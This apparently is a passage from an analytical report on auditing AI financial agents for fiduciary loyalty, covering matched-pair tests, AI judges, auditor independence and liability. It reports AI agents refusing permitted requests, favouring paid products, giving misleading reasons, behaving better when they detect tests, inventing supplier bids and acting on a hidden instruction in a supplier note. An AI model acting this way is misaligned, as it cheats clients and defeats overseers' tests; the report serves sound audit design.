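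An agent that passes its tests in January may behave differently in March, after the AI company updates the model or the brokerage adds a sentence to the instructions, so the auditor should also watch totals between tests. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 separate recommendations a week, and usually 10 percent of them favor the brokerage's funds. Chance would typically move that share by about 0.3 percentage points, so a jump to 12 percent needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, such as a cut in the funds' fees.

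### Running the same decision with one fact changed

An auditor can run an AI agent on two cases that differ in one fact, such as whether a commission is paid. This matched-pair test comes close to having the agent make the same decision without the commission, which a court cannot make a trustee do. In the test used by So and Imas, the fact that changed was which executive would receive a bonus.

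To test the client's agent, the auditor changes only which fund pays the brokerage. The two index funds keep their names, holdings and fees of 0.65 and 0.05 percent, and the client keeps her age, savings and goals. The brokerage receives the more expensive fund's fee in version A and the cheaper fund's fee in version B. The auditor puts this information wherever the agent would normally find it, such as in the brokerage's instructions or product database.

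| Choice in version A (costlier fund pays the brokerage) | Choice in version B (cheaper fund pays the brokerage) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper fund | Cheaper fund | The payment made no difference |
| Costlier fund | Cheaper fund | The agent followed the payment |
| Costlier fund | Costlier fund | The advice was poor, but not because of the payment |
| Cheaper fund | Costlier fund | The agent chose inconsistently |

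Only the second row counts as a failure of loyalty here. Suppose the auditor runs 300 independent pairs and finds no such failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At p = 1 percent, this is 4.9 percent. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent for cases like those tested. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 pairs without a failure.

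A limit of 1 percent allows a lot of harm when an agent serves a million clients, because up to 10,000 of them could get the costlier fund. If each invested $400,000 for ten years, together they would end up with about $390 million less.

The pairs also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor tests 30 clients ten times each, and the agent always treats the same client the same way. The 300 pairs then amount to only 30 independent tests, and the limit rises to 9.5 percent. Drawing 300 clients at random from the accounts the agent serves would be better. Even then, a good result for index funds would be weak evidence of how the agent chooses annuities.

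A firm could also repeat the test until its agent passed. If the agent's true failure rate were 1 percent, the firm would have a 63 percent chance of at least one clean result in 20 attempts. The auditor should therefore run the test, or at least see the results of every attempt.

A choice between funds that charge 0.65 and 0.05 percent is easy, and an agent might be biased only when two funds are about equally good. If both charged 0.30 percent, the agent might switch between them at random, so the auditor would have to count the switches in each direction. Suppose the agent switches in 40 of 300 pairs. If the payment had no effect, about 20 of those switches should be toward the fund with the payment. If 30 were, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce 30 or more only about 0.1 percent of the time.

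Running an agent again with one thing changed can also show how much a breach harms the principal, whereas a court has to estimate the harm by imagining what would have happened without the breach. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu ran a simple negotiating program with and without one sentence that disclosed its principal's limit. Adding the sentence reduced the program's score for negotiated gains from 0.70 to zero.

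An auditor cannot use software tests to replay decisions made by the brokerage's staff, such as the instruction to keep 10 percent of every account in the firm's own cash product. To find out why someone chose that figure, the auditor would need emails and interviews, as a court would.

### Greenwood's test suite

Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals*, which includes the survey of consumer terms described earlier, also contains a small public test of fiduciary conduct with 47 scenarios, 40 for consumers and seven for businesses. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. Its instructions included an explicit contract with duties such as loyalty, care and disclosure, and limits such as a $200 spending cap per purchase and a list of approved sellers. Seven checks in code looked for specific behavior, and a larger model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply matched a description of what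 a faithful agent should do.

In the April 2026 run, the agent passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. Greenwood classifies the seven failures as refusals of permitted requests. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the agent replied that it could only make purchases. It gave a similar reason for not recommending a restaurant. It also refused to produce a credit report on a man named John Doe for a bank. That refusal seems defensible, since the model had no access to credit records.

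Only three scenarios tested conflicts of interest. The agent passed all three, but by the formula above, three passes rule out only failure rates above about 63 percent. One passing reply recommended televisions without explicitly disclosing the seller's affiliate payments, which an investment adviser would have had to disclose.

Greenwood's experience also shows that auditors need to check their own tests. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to disclose a 5 percent commission from a software company, but the commission was missing from the data used for the check, so a December 2025 run was recorded as a pass. The April version marks such cases "not applicable". The agent's perfect score for asking users to confirm purchases still has a similar problem, because it includes the restaurant request, which involved no purchase.

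The suite tested single written replies and no real purchases, so an agent that asked "Would you like me to proceed?" passed the confirmation check without showing that it would wait for an answer. Greenwood also did not run the model without the contract, so the results do not show how much the contract helped. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* did run each case both with and without instructions about loyalty.

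*Observable Contractual Loyalty* (Loyal Agents, 2026), the project's website, presents the April release. Loyal Agents publishes the agent's replies with the judge's scores and reasons, so outsiders can challenge a verdict. A brokerage could reuse the method, but it would need far more scenarios about conflicts, built around its own products and current model.

### When the agent's reasons or behavior mislead

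An auditor who reads an agent's reasoning may not learn why it chose a fund, because a model's explanation may omit the real reason. In one case, a model told a CEO about a departing chemist but not about the CEO's bonus. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

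Stated reasons are still useful as leads, because the auditor can test them. Suppose the agent says it chose the brokerage's fund for its "convenient account reporting". The auditor gives the outside fund the same reporting and runs the case again. If the agent still chooses the brokerage's fund, the reporting was not essential to the choice. The auditor then also removes the payment. If the agent switches only then, the payment is the more likely reason.

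Matched-pair tests can also mislead, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, expects the most capable models to recognize evaluations increasingly often, making the results less useful. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* includes 25 cases written after training ended, which prevents a model from memorizing the answers but not from recognizing a test.

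An auditor can make a test harder for the agent to recognize by starting from real client files and changing one fact in each. It can also open ordinary-looking test accounts without telling the staff who run the agent. The best check may be to compare test results with live ones. If no test client receives the more expensive fund but 2 percent of real clients in similar circumstances do, the auditor should doubt the test results before relying on them.

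### AI models as judges

Code can score an agent's choice between two funds. Other duties, such as explaining a risk clearly, are harder to score, and a large audit may produce too many replies for people to read. Many tests therefore use another AI model as the judge. Greenwood used GPT-4o but did not measure how much its verdicts would vary if it judged the same replies repeatedly. Rerunning the whole test changed average scores by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but verdicts on individual cases could still have changed.

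Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If n judges have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones. The judges in that study were rating text, so the figure for audits may differ.

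An AI judge that misses failures also weakens the statistics. If it catches only 80 percent of them, finding no failures in 300 cases supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent. The auditor can estimate the judge's error rate by having human experts recheck a random sample of replies, including ones that passed. It makes sense to use code for questions with definite answers and the AI judge for the rest.

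### Who pays the auditor?

The auditor has a conflict of interest too if the brokerage chooses it, pays it and can replace it after a bad report. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how far the auditor's AI tools share models and other components with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. For control, a review by the agent or its operators scores 0, one by another team in the same firm scores 1, one by an outside auditor that the firm pays scores 2, and one by an auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access, scores 3.

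The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. A regulator's auditor would therefore score 0 if it used the same model as the agent and relied on the agent's own account of events. If a company will not disclose what its model is built on, the second grade cannot exceed 1.

In the example used to illustrate the scheme, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's note containing a hidden instruction and, as a result, fails to report a problem. The table gives the calculated chance that each auditor would find the problem and report it.

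| Auditor | AI used in the audit | Chance of finding and reporting the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | Same model family as the agent | 5.9% |
| Outside firm paid by the company | Same model family as the agent | 8.9% |
| Company's own team | Different models plus fixed checks | 51.6% |
| Outside firm paid by the company | Different models plus fixed checks | 77.3% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator | Different models plus fixed checks | 85.9% |

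In this calculation, changing the auditor's AI matters more than changing who pays. But Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, rather than measured, the share of findings that each auditor reports: 60 percent for a company's own team, 90 percent for an outside firm paid by the company, and 100 percent for a regulator's auditor. The 90 percent figure seems generous for an auditor whose largest customer is the brokerage.

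A regulator could assign auditors and charge all brokerages a common fee to pay them, so that no auditor would depend on pleasing the firm it examined. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes a plan for a neutral service that would rate agents on performance and on duties such as loyalty and care. Retail clients could use such ratings without reading an audit, but the service will need funding that does not come from the firms whose agents it rates. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require that a named person sign the audit's conclusion and have authority to withhold it, so an AI system cannot issue the opinion.

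### What an outside auditor would need

To carry out these checks at the brokerage, an outside auditor would need:

- the exact version of the model behind each decision, with its settings;
- every version of the agent's instructions, client questionnaire and list of approved products, with dates and the reasons for changes;
- the information the agent had for each decision, including any documents it opened, and its full reply;
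- a complete log of orders, payments and messages, plus statements from the bank or exchange;
- what the brokerage and its affiliates earn from each product, and any staff bonuses that depend on sales;
- a copy of the system that cannot place real trades, where the auditor can change facts and run thousands of cases;
- the right to choose which accounts to examine, with names and other identifying details removed where possible.

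The brokerage may resist disclosing what it earns, but without those figures the auditor cannot know which fact to change in a matched-pair test. Kolt and colleagues point out that regulation could help researchers get the technical access they need to evaluate systems in use.

The log should also identify the agent. When an agent uses a client's password, outside records may show only that the client placed an order. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose digital credentials that would identify the user, the firm controlling the agent and the scope of the agent's authority. An auditor or court could then tell whether the client or the agent had acted, and whether the agent had permission.

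Preserving the model may be the hardest requirement to meet. Greenwood could not specify a dated version of gpt-4o-mini in the setup for the April run, and AI companies regularly withdraw old models. Employees may have up to six years to sue under ERISA, so a firm that manages pension money should make sure its license keeps each version available for at least that long. If the firm cannot produce the version that made a disputed decision, the auditor could resolve the doubt against it, as courts do when a trustee's invoices are missing.

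## Does a legal duty still work when the agent cannot be punished?

An auditor who finds that an AI agent has favored the brokerage's own fund cannot fine the agent, take away its license or shame it in front of its colleagues. Human fiduciaries face all of these threats. Sitkoff (2014) calls deterrence the "functional core" of fiduciary obligation, in a passage that Kolt (2026) quotes in the published version of *Governing AI Agents*. If that is right, applying fiduciary duties to software may reproduce their wording without the deterrence that makes them work.

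A broad duty gives the fiduciary a lot of freedom and relies on the fear of a later judgment to prevent abuse. Easterbrook and Fischel compared this to punishing bank robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. An agent that does not fear judgment has the same freedom, but that deterrent does not restrain it. It also has no professional reputation to lose and no colleagues whose standards it learned to share.

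Giving the agent something to lose could make matters worse. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with everyone it served. A program that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down.

Designers could instead write the legal penalty into the agent's objective, but the agent would then calculate whether a breach is profitable. If the only penalty is disgorgement, which means giving up the gains from the breach, the agent can expect a profit unless discovery is certain.

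### Deterring and guiding

Fiduciary duties also guide people who have no wish to cheat. An honest trustee still needs to know whether she may buy a painting from the trust or keep most of its money in Kodak stock, and the duties and past cases help her decide. The duties can guide a software agent too, even if it does not fear punishment, because its training, instructions and code can all include that guidance.

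The tests described earlier suggest that guidance has to be specific. Naming the CEO's bonus as a conflict removed most of the bonus's effect, while calling models fiduciaries did little to steady their advice. Threats were less promising, since most of the older models that Biancotti and colleagues tested behaved worse when they faced the prospect of an internal audit.

Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through lack of competence, not lack of motivation, so punishment would not address the problem anyway. This is true of an agent that miscalculates a trading fee, but less convincing for one that recommends a flight at twice the price after its deployer mentions a commission.

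The case for relying on deterrence is also weaker for software. Searching every bank customer to prevent crime would be slow and intrusive, but a brokerage can test an agent on thousands of cases before it handles a client's money, and reject it if it fails. Testing can partly replace the fear of punishment, provided that someone has a reason to test.

### Deterring the firm instead

Unlike the agent, the deployer cares about money. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) treats the people and companies that use AI as the responsible parties. It would hold them liable for what an agent does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, and for offering others a program that creates foreseeable risks. The paper argues that replacing a person with a program should not lower the duty owed, and that a company using AI for fiduciary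 work should owe the highest level of care.

Werbach's *Agents, Inc* lists conditions that law needs to function, including an identifiable responsible party, a traceable cause and, for financial transactions, available funds. A registered brokerage with good records can usually meet them. For such a firm, the inability to punish the agent changes only who must be held to the duty. But if a client has given her password to a general-purpose assistant whose provider accepts no duty, there may be nobody to deter, which nearly defeats the duty.

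Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. She argues that AI agents break this pattern because they sometimes act without any such person. A brokerage could restore the pattern by naming an officer who answers for the agent.

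*How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the related problem of deciding whether several cooperating systems are one agent or many. Suppose the client's agent takes research from a second agent and places orders through a third. If the brokerage is liable to the client for all three, she can recover her money without the court having to decide which one made the mistake.

A brokerage that licenses its model may be unable to predict the model's mistakes or retrain it, and Kolt warns that companies may point to an agent's autonomy to escape blame. But the brokerage still decides whether to use the model, which accounts it can reach, how much it can trade and when a person must approve an order. Ayres and Balkin include the decision to use AI among the choices the law should regulate, so a model's unpredictability is a reason for the brokerage to give it less authority.

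If the brokerage is liable only when it has been careless, the client bears the cost of errors that reasonable testing would have missed. Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, would move that cost to the brokerage and give it a reason to demand better models from developers.

Insurance may weaken either kind of liability. In Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), some legal scholars and computer scientists thought that liability could give companies adequate incentives. Others noted that liability promotes safety only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it, which they seem not to have done in cybersecurity. Insurance gives a brokerage no incentive to run matched-pair tests if running them doesn't lower its premium.

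### Agents that obey the law for its own sake

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building respect for the law into the agent. It contrasts this agent with an "AI henchman", which serves its principal loyally and breaks the law whenever the benefit outweighs the risk of being caught. A henchman may still obey many laws, just as a drug smuggler may keep to the speed limit to avoid the police.

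In legal philosophy, Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what may happen to him if he breaks it, while H.L.A. Hart described people who accept legal rules as a guide to their own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether software can truly accept a rule, but argue that developers can design it to behave like someone who does.

The distinction is useful for testing a brokerage's agent. An agent built like Holmes's bad man might recommend the cheaper fund when an audit seemed likely and the brokerage's own fund otherwise. An agent built on Hart's model would recommend the cheaper fund either way.

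O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for their proposal is strongest where AI exercises government power, and they are unsure when to require it elsewhere. They prioritize criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, so applying the proposal to fiduciary duties in finance would be an extension, though a natural one, since fiduciary duties are also law.

They also want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without giving the agents rights. At the workshop, some participants worried that this would draw attention away from developers, while others thought that a fair hearing would require some rights, such as a right to counsel. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines existing legal entities as possible models for such a status.

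A financial agent does not need a new legal status to follow fiduciary rules. Kolt and colleagues point out that developers can design a system to follow the rules that would bind a human in the same role, whether or not those rules legally bind the system. They do not regard this as a substitute for regulating developers and deployers. Fear of a lawsuit may still restrain a human adviser whose conscience fails. An agent whose training fails has no such fear, so the brokerage's liability and fixed limits in code have to restrain it instead.

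Developers must also decide how strictly an agent should follow the law. Lawfare notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. This is a weak reason to relax the duty of loyalty, since clients gain nothing from an occasional hidden commission, but a stronger reason to allow some flexibility in the duty of prudence. An agent that applied prudence rigidly might sell a family's shares against the terms of a will.

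### Judging conduct without intentions

Some laws apply only to people who acted with a certain intention. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so such laws could excuse harm merely because a program caused it. They suggest that courts could either presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions or compare its conduct with an objective standard such as reasonable care. Laws often require proof of intention so that fear of liability does not discourage people from lawful speech or action, but programs have no such freedom to protect.

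Fiduciary law needs little adjustment here, because it depends less on intention than many other areas of law do. Neither *Keech* nor *Capital Gains* required proof of bad intent. A court can decide whether a prudent adviser would have bought a fund, and who profited from the purchase, without making a finding about the model's intent.

Intention still matters in other claims, such as fraud. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Like Ayres and Balkin's approach, this does not require treating the system as a legal person.

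An objective standard also needs a point of comparison. Lawfare discusses a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis to call an AI system's conduct unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average among all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose human advisers give seriously unsuitable advice to 4 percent of clients and one model gives it to 8 percent. If each group serves half the market, the average is 6 percent and the model fails the test. If the model takes 95 percent of the market, the average rises to 7.8 percent. If it takes the whole market, its own rate is the average, so it cannot fail however high that rate is. A duty of prudence that does not depend on the average avoids this problem.

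### One adviser with a million clients

Suppose that 10,000 human advisers have 100 clients each, and that each adviser independently has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake that costs each client $10,000. About 100 advisers will make the mistake, and the total loss will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million. If one model with the same 1 percent chance advises all 1 million clients, the expected loss is still $100 million, but there is a 99 percent chance of no loss and a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion loss.

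Scale also weakens the brokerage's incentive to be careful. If it has only $1 billion and no insurance, it can repay at most a tenth of that loss. Its own expected cost is 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million. It would lose money by spending $30 million on tests that removed the risk, even though the tests would save clients $100 million on average. A regulator could require more capital or insurance, or make the brokerage release each new version gradually. If only 10,000 clients received it at first, an error caught then would cost them at most $100 million.

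Advice that is prudent for each client can also be dangerous when a million clients follow it. Suppose an agent sells $5,000 of a client's stock each time the market falls by 1 percent. One client's sales have no noticeable effect on prices, but a million clients following the same rule would sell $5 billion. If every $10 billion of sales lowers prices by 1 percent, each 1 percent fall causes a further fall of 0.5 percent, which triggers more sales.

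Let *s* be the initial fall and *f* the further fall that follows each 1 percent. The total fall is then

s / (1 − f)

The table applies this to an initial fall of 4 percent. All the numbers are invented, and real prices would not respond so regularly.

| Clients | What the agent does after each 1% fall | f | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Sells $5,000 of stock per client | 0.0005 | 4.0% |
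| 1 million | Sells $5,000 of stock per client | 0.5 | 8.0% |
| 1.5 million | Sells $5,000 of stock per client | 0.75 | 16.0% |
| 1 million | Buys $1,000 of stock per client to restore an equal split | −0.1 | 3.6% |

The last row shows that a shared rule can also steady prices, because agents that rebalance buy when others sell. But Wang's agents sold most of their stock in the simulated 2020 crash. In Ross and Lo's tests, web searches made most models' portfolios more alike. Neither study measured an effect on market prices, so they show only that many agents could plausibly sell together.

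Scale therefore limits what fiduciary standards can achieve. A brokerage with a million clients should consider how its sales would hurt them, but it owes no duty to other firms' clients. Suppose ten brokerages use the same model for 100,000 clients each. Each would calculate that its own sales deepen a 4 percent fall in prices to 4.2 percent, but the combined sales of all ten would deepen it to 8 percent. All ten could act prudently for their own clients and still cause the larger fall, so a regulator that can see their combined positions has to address the risk.

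### Loyalty at an outsider's expense

An agent can also be loyal to its principal while harming others, as in the vending machine simulation where a model invented supplier bids. Kolt notes that agents working for competing sellers might learn to collude, which would benefit the sellers and harm their customers.

The law already limits what a principal can ask for. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that an agent must obey only lawful instructions, that a promise to perform an unlawful act is unenforceable, and that an agent who breaks the law remains personally liable even if the principal ordered the act. A company director who intentionally makes the company break the law breaches a duty to the company itself.

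In the earlier example of the woman selling her car for $15,000, her agent should keep secret that she would accept $12,000, because this protects her negotiating position. But it should not invent another buyer who has offered $14,500, because that would deceive the real buyer into paying more.

A human agent who might be sued has a personal reason to refuse such a lie. An AI henchman has none, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect some people to want one, because many customers might not mind if their agent broke the law in small ways for them. The researchers note that a henchman would not betray its principal in exchange for a lighter sentence, and might hide a crime from its principal so that the principal could deny knowing about it. An AI agent's loyalty has the same limits as a human agent's, but developers have to build those limits in, and the firms and users behind the agent have to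 bear the liability. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a rule for AI agents could prohibit false statements without requiring proof that the agent knew they were false.

Kolt would have agents promote a wider range of interests than their users', since some legal conduct harms outsiders. Some workshop participants suggested fiduciary duties to groups as broad as the general public. Such broad duties would make loyalty much harder to check. An agent that balanced the client's retirement against everyone else's welfare could justify almost any portfolio, and the brokerage might describe its own profit as a public benefit. It is safer for the agent to serve the client within the law, and for legislatures to change the law when legal conduct does too much harm. A client selling her car may sometimes get less than a dishonest agent would have got her, but she is also less likely to be cheated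 when she buys the next one.
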